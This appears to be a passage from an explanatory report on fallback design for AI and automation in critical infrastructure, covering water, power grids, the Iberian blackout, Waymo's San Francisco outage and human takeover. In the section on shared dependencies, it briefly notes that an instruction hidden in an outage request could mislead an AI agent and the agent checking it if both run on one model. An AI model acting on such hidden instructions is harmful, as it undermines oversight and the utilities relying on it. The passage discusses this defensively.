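CISA and its partners suggest returning to a non-AI system when, for example, a model's output falls below a performance or safety threshold. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They leave the numbers to each operator. The town with the 2,000-cubic-metre tank might choose these:

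| Rung | Trigger for moving to it | Information needed | How long it can last | Condition for going back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation: the learned forecast sets the pumping | Normal conditions | Weather, past demand, tank level | Indefinitely, with monitoring | Already at the top |
| Simpler automation: pump 200 an hour from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Forecast wrong by more than 100, a drift alarm or no weather data | Clock, tank level | While the morning peak stays below 1,600 | Forecast within 100 on seven mornings in a row |
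| Local control: the PLC starts the pump below 1,800 and stops it at 1,950 | No contact with the control centre for 15 minutes | Tank level | While the level sensor works | Link steady for a day, PLC program checked |
| Minimum service: the town lives off the tank and restricts use | Pump or PLC out of action | Someone reading a gauge at the tank | About 3 to 8 hours from 6 a.m. | Pump runs for an hour under supervision |
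| Safe stop: close the outlet and hand out bottled water | Water may be unsafe | Laboratory tests | While bottled water lasts | Pipes flushed, tests clear |

The fixed schedule fills the tank by six and leaves 500 cubic metres at nine. It pumps 80 cubic metres more than the original plan, which costs an extra $8 a night at $0.10 per cubic metre. Local control leaves 960 cubic metres at nine because the PLC restarts the pump at 6:12, when the tank drops below 1,800, but this uses expensive daytime electricity. The PLC's ordinary rule, which starts the pump below 400, would act too late. On a normal morning, the first two steps down therefore cost the town some money but leave its supply intact.

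The conditions for returning to a higher level of service are stricter than the triggers for dropping to a lower one, as with the return from a backup controller. During the seven mornings, the forecast runs but doesn't control anything.

Some faults disable several fallback levels at once. If the level sensor sticks at 60%, the PLC calculates that the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres, never stops the pump and eventually overfills the tank. The town would have to skip local control and send someone to read the gauge. The trigger for switching levels should therefore depend on what has failed as well as on how badly the system is performing.

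The utility also has to decide which uses come first when it can provide only a minimum service. PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, has proposed "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. The town's objective might be 200 cubic metres an hour, enough for the hospital and for drinking and washing. If the pump fails at six with 1,920 cubic metres in the tank and 400 set aside for fires, the remaining 1,520 would last three hours at normal use, or seven and a half at the minimum rate. Stopping the supply completely is a last resort because the pipes would lose pressure.

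### What counts as safe in each sector

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping where a collision is unlikely. A car travelling at 65 mph can stop in its lane in about five seconds, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. But reaching an exit a mile away at 45 mph takes 80 seconds, so the car needs backup sensors and steering that work for at least that long. Even a well-parked car may block an ambulance, and the risk grows when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during San Francisco's power cut.

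A power grid has much less time. When generation falls short, the frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 hertz, and relays disconnect blocks of customers at set frequencies to save the rest. This is called load shedding. The initial rate of fall is

f × P / (2 × E)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the lost generation and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. If an isolated 50-hertz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2.5 gigawatts, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second. It reaches 49 hertz, where shedding might begin, in 1.6 seconds, unless other plants respond first. Nobody could approve the action in that time.

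Load shedding has become less dependable. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes a five-year international trend in which load-shedding schemes have disconnected less load than expected, partly because of small generators on local networks. If a neighbourhood uses 10 megawatts and its rooftop solar panels generate 7, disconnecting it saves the grid only 3 megawatts. If the panels generate 12, disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 megawatts worse. Operators used to check their sheddable load once a year or less often, mostly for peak demand, but some now display it in real time.

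A grid can also split into islands that run separately, but each island needs roughly enough generation for its own customers. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes an island that had too little. An overloaded line disconnected, and then the area's two remaining connections tripped. Generation was so far below demand that load shedding couldn't stop the frequency from falling, and the island collapsed immediately.

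An aircraft that loses satellite navigation can continue for hours using inertial sensors. These measure acceleration and rotation, from which software calculates how far the aircraft has moved, but the error grows with time. If an airliner's system drifts by one nautical mile an hour and its route allows an error of five nautical miles, it can fly for five hours before exceeding the limit. A position fix from ground-based radio beacons resets the error. A small drone with cheap sensors has far less time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

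How much position error a ship can tolerate depends on where it is. An unnoticed current of one knot carries a ship 100 metres sideways in a little over three minutes, which could put it aground in a narrow channel but matters little in open sea. Radar and visible landmarks can correct the error near the coast.

Crews or software should stop relying on satellite positions when they differ from the other sources by more than drift can explain, and resume only after the sources have agreed for some time. But if the navigation system constantly corrects its inertial position with satellite data, a spoofer can slowly shift both together.

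### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people. AI plays no part in the official explanation, but the event tested automatic fallbacks on a scale that no experiment could. The timeline below draws on ENTSO-E's presentation of the official findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), as well as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and an account in the trade publication Digital Substation.

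| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate twice, and operators damp the oscillations |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding is under way |
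| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | Both countries are fully blacked out |

The automatic defences were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, but the problem that day was high voltage. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, so a plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb 10 at half output and none after it tripped, even if the voltage was rising. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage and caused more disconnections.

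Load shedding worked as designed in both Spain and Portugal but couldn't stop the Iberian blackout. In a general discussion of such schemes, EPRI explains that shedding load can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. The operators' earlier response to the oscillations also raised the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the actions in that response were predefined.

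Spain also had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and didn't have time. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. France switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

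Even the official scale for grading incidents suits slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, but *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report on the blackout, shows that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds.

The parties emphasise different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, stresses that some power plants failed to provide the voltage control that the rules required. EPRI, in a review funded by two power companies, points to the operator's heavy use of manual switching and the small number of large plants online to control voltage. The expert panel found weaknesses of both kinds and no single root cause. Digital Substation reports that calculations that morning had shown the grid could survive the loss of any one component. The grid then lost many within seconds.

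T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that protective devices, one fallback that did work, separated Iberia from France and kept the disturbance from spreading further into Europe.

Spanish and Portuguese operators restored supply by bringing in power from grids that were still running and by using black starts, in which a power plant restarts without outside electricity and supplies a small, separate part of the grid, called an island. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Spain began with its links to France and Morocco, while Portugal began with black starts at two plants. Several Spanish attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and neighbouring areas had to re-energise those regions. Portugal had its whole transmission grid back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m.

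Telephone failures at local network companies and power plants slowed the work, as did rooftop solar that operators could not monitor or control. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of voice and data communication that doesn't depend on public networks. It also recommends that defence plans respond to fast changes in voltage. The town's ladder also needs triggers for different kinds of failure. If its only triggers were low water and bad forecasts, contaminated water in a full tank would not activate it.

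### Load shedding by a learned model

Researchers have also tried using AI as the fallback. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that link two unrelated parts of a grid. The attacker uses a measurement from one place to change something in another, creating feedback that makes the grid's oscillations grow. Such attacks are not common today.

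Disconnecting the right customers can break the feedback, but which customers those are depends on the attack. In one simulation, disconnecting the load at bus 6 stopped the first attack but made the second worse, although both attackers altered the same point on the grid. A fixed list of loads to disconnect therefore wouldn't work reliably.

The proposed defence has three steps:

1. An alarm looks for growing oscillations by fitting a set of waves to the latest measurements.
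2. A neural network takes ten seconds of readings from the whole grid and predicts, for each load, whether disconnecting it would make the grid stable.
3. An operator or another program chooses from the loads that the network marks as stabilising.

Tackett and colleagues trained and tested the network on 12,808 simulated cases from a 14-bus grid. Its overall F1 score was 0.92, and it classified 92% of the 2,561 test cases correctly. But only 23% of the disconnections in the test set would have stabilised the grid, so answering "unstable" every time would have been right in 77% of cases. The results for stabilising loads are therefore more informative. When the network marked a load as stabilising, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 68% of the disconnections that would have worked. For many attacks, no single disconnection works.

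The test covered only about half of the possible combinations of attack and load. The researchers discarded runs in which the simulation stopped too early, which may have removed some of the most violent cases. All of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the simulation tool.

On a real grid, this model would depend on fast readings from the whole grid, because ordinary control-room data are too slow. The attacker is probably using the same communication network that would carry those readings. The researchers did not test falsified sensor readings or communication delays. Ten seconds of readings would also have been a long time in Iberia, where the grid fell out of step three seconds after the trips near Badajoz.

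A model like this adds resilience if it offers an extra option and the existing relays still work without it. If a utility removes those relays or makes them wait for the model's output, the grid depends on one more component that can fail. Running separate copies across the grid would avoid the delay of sending data to a central site, but if many copies disconnected loads at the same moment, they could destabilise the grid.

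### When protections fail together

Two protections that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in 10,000 demands, but only if their failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several protections at once because they share a dependency. Engineers often estimate its effect with a number β, the share of each protection's failures that come from a shared cause. If each protection fails with probability p, then

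chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 - β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences.

| Share of failures with a shared cause, β | How often both fail when p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

If one failure in ten has a shared cause, joint failure is almost 11 times as likely as calculated for independent failures. On 18 May 2025, excessive voltage tripped every transformer between North Macedonia's 400-kilovolt and 110-kilovolt networks and blacked out the country (ENTSO-E, 2026). Having several transformers didn't prevent the blackout because the same excessive voltage reached them all.

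When many utilities share a cloud service, one outage can affect them all at once. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If 20 utilities run their forecasts on the same service, they all lose them during the same nine hours. If they used separate services, the outages would usually fall on different days, and neighbours could lend staff or water tankers.

A shared vendor creates a similar risk. If one company maintains both the AI scheduler and the fixed schedule that replaces it, a faulty update could disable both. A shared language model is harder to notice, because two agents from different vendors may run on the same one. If an instruction hidden in an outage request misled the first agent, it would then probably also mislead the agent that checks its work. The consultancy Bain points out in *Resilience by Design* (2026) that access to a model can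 also end for political reasons, such as export controls.

A practical test gives utilities better evidence than asking suppliers which clouds and models they use. The town could disconnect its cloud link for a day, with staff standing by, and see which fallback levels still work.

### The Carnegie agenda and the cost of redundancy

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to power, transport and communications, while its data centres need electricity, water and telecoms. A few large companies own much of the computing, and cloud outages have already shown the danger of this concentration. As AI displaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails.

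The paper urges governments and businesses to apply established methods of managing technological risk now, before changes become too expensive or impractical. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. The exposed PLCs in the July 2026 water attacks support the comparison. The argument is stronger for future systems than for current ones, because most named grid deployments only forecast, detect or advise, and operators could probably manage without them for a while.

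Two-way dependence would matter most after a blackout, when an operator might need a cloud-based tool to restart the grid while the data centre running that tool is without grid power. The data centre's own generators would help only if they had enough fuel and the network links still worked. The Iberian panel's proposed 24-hour standard for communications would therefore also suit the lower rungs of the ladder, which should work for a day without the cloud, the public telephone network or grid power.

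The main objection is cost. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes spare data centres and computing capacity as necessary for continuity, but finds that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. It calls for at least $500 billion in extra investment in "AI compute generation" by 2030, plus $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. Small water utilities often can't afford to build redundancy, although Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* notes that large technology companies, wealthy states and major energy firms can.

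The cost is easier to justify for some protections than for others. Suppose the town needs its protections ten times a year, each one fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and an incident that none of them stops costs $1 million.

| Protections | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| One | $100,000 |
| Two, with 10% of failures from a shared cause | $10,800 |
| Three, with the same shared cause | $10,000 |
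| Two, with 1% of failures from a shared cause | $2,000 |

If each protection costs $15,000 a year, the second is well worth buying, but the third isn't because it saves only about $800. Making the first two more independent saves $8,800, so any further money is better spent on that if it costs less than $8,800.

A fallback can also be less capable than the system it replaces. The town's fixed schedule needs no second AI system or data centre, and running it every night would cost about $2,900 a year in extra electricity. The larger expense may be keeping enough staff who can run the pump by hand.

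## Handing control to people

Most fallbacks need people to run them or decide when to use them. Those people can be hardest to reach when the automation most depends on them, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

The main power cut began at 1:09 p.m. that Saturday and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive. The local utility attributed it to a fire at a substation. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark.

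Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and it waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet.

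In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic signals were dark as early as noon, but the cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and worked faster to park or recall the remaining cars.

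The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a public transit vehicle by 41. One got in the way of fire crews at the burning substation, and another blocked a street leading to a second fire.

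Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it thinks its staff were too busy to record every incident.

### When every car asks at once

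Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour from its driverless cars and normally receive 100. If the cars' problems are independent, the staff will usually receive between about 80 and 120 requests an hour, so the company seems to have far more staff than it needs.

During the outage, 1,000 requests arrive each hour and staff answer 600, so the backlog grows by 400 an hour. After one hour, a new request has 400 ahead of it and waits 40 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 80 minutes. If the power returns after one hour and requests fall back to 100 an hour, staff still need 48 minutes to clear the backlog.

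| Change | Requests an hour | Answers an hour | Wait after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 40 minutes |
| Half as many staff again | 1,000 | 900 | 7 minutes |
| Cars know about the outage and ask half as often | 500 | 600 | Almost none |

Staff could also answer the most urgent requests first. If 100 of the 1,000 come from cars blocking a junction or an ambulance, staff answer those almost immediately. They can then give only 500 answers an hour to the other 900, whose wait after one hour rises from 40 minutes to 48.

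A real queue can grow faster than this, because a waiting car blocks others, which then ask for help too. Smith, a law professor, noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the outage. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. If the power cut had also disabled the mobile networks, the cars could not have received remote help.

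Human help is another shared component that can cause a common-cause failure. A company that hires enough staff for independent problems will run short when one event affects every car, pump or substation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) put the number of remote assistants on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One assistant for about 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day but too few when many cars need help at once.

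### What changed after the outage

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the queue example, this kind of change works better than increasing staff by half.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cause of Waymo's San Francisco outage appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with the fleet, and joint exercises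 to test them. Waymo, however, saw no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first, but declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on a US Senate investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how long a real queue for help would become.

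California's new rules require driverless-car companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, tell their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, and give responders a way to override a car manually, according to the California DMV. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor wrote that the manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A fix for one emergency may not help in the next, since marking a region as blacked out does not help cars deal with a crowd leaving a fireworks display.

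### The ironies of automation

Automation can make operators worse at taking control, so more staff would not solve every problem. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators then get less practice at routine work and their skills fade, but they still have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill. The rest of the time, they watch for rare failures, and people are bad at staying alert for those.

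In the town with the water tank, five operators sharing the nightly pumping plan would each write it by hand 73 times a year. If software takes over and hands back 2% of nights, each operator would write only one or two plans a year, likely during heatwaves or storms.

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that, according to the accident report, a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude contributed to the crash. Airline guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise flying by hand.

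People also need time to take over. In a driving simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. At 65 mph, a car covers about 58 metres in 2 seconds and 750 metres in 26. A system designed for the average driver would give the slowest drivers too little warning.

Some people still trust automation after seeing it fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building and then staged a fire emergency. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just watched it navigate badly. The experiment was small and took place outside a control room, but it suggests that seeing a system make mistakes may not be enough to make operators doubt it.

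The best measurements of skill loss come from medicine. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes two studies in which people who had become proficient on a robotic surgery simulator stopped practising for 6 or 12 weeks. They came back slower and less accurate. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners a year later had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second figure is very uncertain.

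Some parts of a skill fade faster than others. *Impact of a Real-Time Feedback Device on the Quality of Chest Compressions* tested members of the public four months after training. Among those trained without the device, a measure of correct timing fell by 47%, while correct hand position fell by only 3%. Control-room work may differ, but these results suggest yearly drills are too infrequent for tasks that depend on speed or timing.

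### What operators need when they take over

An operator taking over in an emergency may face dozens of alarms with a single cause. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ranking the alarms helps. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. Two groups of about 23 people each differed only in whether the system filtered out less important alarms.

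In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague made repairs. The group with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor stable for longer, though the other group adjusted the cooling more accurately. In two easier scenarios without an alarm flood, the groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

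This is modest evidence that ranking helps when alarms are numerous. With 31 comparisons between the two groups, one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Experienced operators might also cope with unranked alarms better than students do.

The warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Suppose the town's pump fails during the morning peak, when the tank loses 500 cubic metres an hour. The operator needs 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 15 to work out what is wrong and 40 to drive to the pump. To protect the fire reserve of 400 cubic metres during that hour, the alarm has to sound while the tank still holds at least 900. If someone is already on site and no drive is needed, about 570 is enough. If the operator has to drive and also spend half an hour finding a manager who can authorise the work, the alarm has to sound at 1,150.

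The operator also needs to know what the software knew and assumed. In the earlier heatwave, the software might hand over at 9:40 p.m. with this on the screen:

| Message | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Forecast suspended: tomorrow will be hotter than 30°C, the training limit | Why the software stopped |
| Tank 60% full, and the flow meter agrees | Which readings to trust |
| Plan assumed a morning peak of 1,500; the last heatwave reached 2,100 | Which assumption may be wrong |
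| Fixed pumping schedule starts at 10 p.m. | What will happen if nobody acts |

The fixed schedule would fill the tank by six, but a peak of 2,100 would empty it shortly before nine. An operator who sees the third message can keep the pump running through breakfast, which leaves 500 in the tank. The words "forecast unavailable" alone would give the operator no reason to do so.

Some control-room tools already help operators decide what to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets them choose. Before an alarm sounds, the experimental panel in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) shows the probable cause of the failure and the procedure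 to follow. But the suggested cause can be wrong, and an operator who trusts the panel too much could accept it without checking.

### Running for weeks by hand

In 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare critical infrastructure for attacks during a conflict. The agency tells operators to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. They should assume that telecoms, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to their control networks.

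The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance published in July, explains how to isolate a system. It warns that isolation will trigger manual processes and recommends cutting connections in stages, with the trigger for each stage set in advance. Its example is a fictional electricity company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the operational network.
2. Stop remote access from inside the company's own premises.
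3. Cut every link between the operational network and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other operators.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

A forecast that runs in the cloud or on an office server would stop reaching the controls at the third stage, so the town should have its fixed schedule running by then. The guidance also recommends a test that isolates all vital systems at once, because testing them one at a time may not reveal dependencies they share. For example, a pump controller might depend on an office server for the correct time. Operators should keep a paper copy of the plan.

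Isolation has its own risks, because isolated systems miss security updates and staff can infect them when moving data on USB sticks. Many utilities also can't physically isolate every site, according to *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a note from WaterISAC, the water sector's security information centre.

Staffing may be the tightest limit on manual operation. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires at least five people, allowing for leave and sickness. Three sites would need at least 15. Many small utilities don't have that many operators, as those that switched to manual operation in July 2026 may have found. Under the guidance, operators identify their critical customers and set a target for how much service to give them. This can also help a utility decide which sites to staff first.

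Drills test whether the plan works and give operators back some of the practice that automation has taken away. The town could turn off its forecast and office link for a night, at first in mild weather with advance notice, and later with a simulated sensor fault. It should record how long staff take to notice each problem and whether the tank stays above its reserve. If each of the five operators did this four times a year, running on the fixed schedule would add about $160 to the annual electricity bill, which is less than the staff time would cost.

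### Supervising limits and modes

Companies and regulators often present a human in the loop as the safeguard that makes an AI system acceptable. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises this idea and distinguishes a control loop, in which a person can change what the machine does, from an information loop, in which the person only learns what it does. An operator who watches a screen but can't intervene in time is only in an information loop.

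Some decisions, such as load shedding, must be made too quickly for a person to step in, and others come too often for a person to check each one carefully. Suppose an operator reviews one recommendation a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous one will appear about once every two shifts, among hundreds of safe ones, and the operator will have a minute to spot it.

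Human advice can also make things worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had said its software can reject such advice.

Supervision can still work if people set the limits and choose the operating mode instead of approving each action. Grid engineers, for example, decide beforehand which customers the relays will disconnect in a shortage. The town's operator can set the range of pumping rates each evening and let the software choose a rate within it.

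Waymo used this kind of supervision in November 2026. It paused its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on the 23rd, before heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A single decision to pause covered the whole fleet before any car needed help. In the 2025 outage, the first signals went dark at about noon, five hours before the requests piled up, so there was time for a similar decision.

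Someone still has to decide in time to pause the driverless cars. A written trigger, such as pausing when 50 traffic signals are dark, would help, although the service would sometimes stop unnecessarily. Pausing also becomes more disruptive as more people rely on the cars. Smith told ABC7 that keeping driverless cars away from major events could only be a short-term solution, because hospital staff and night-shift cleaners still have to travel. Water and power utilities can't pause at all, so their staff need a slower or simpler mode that they have practised running.
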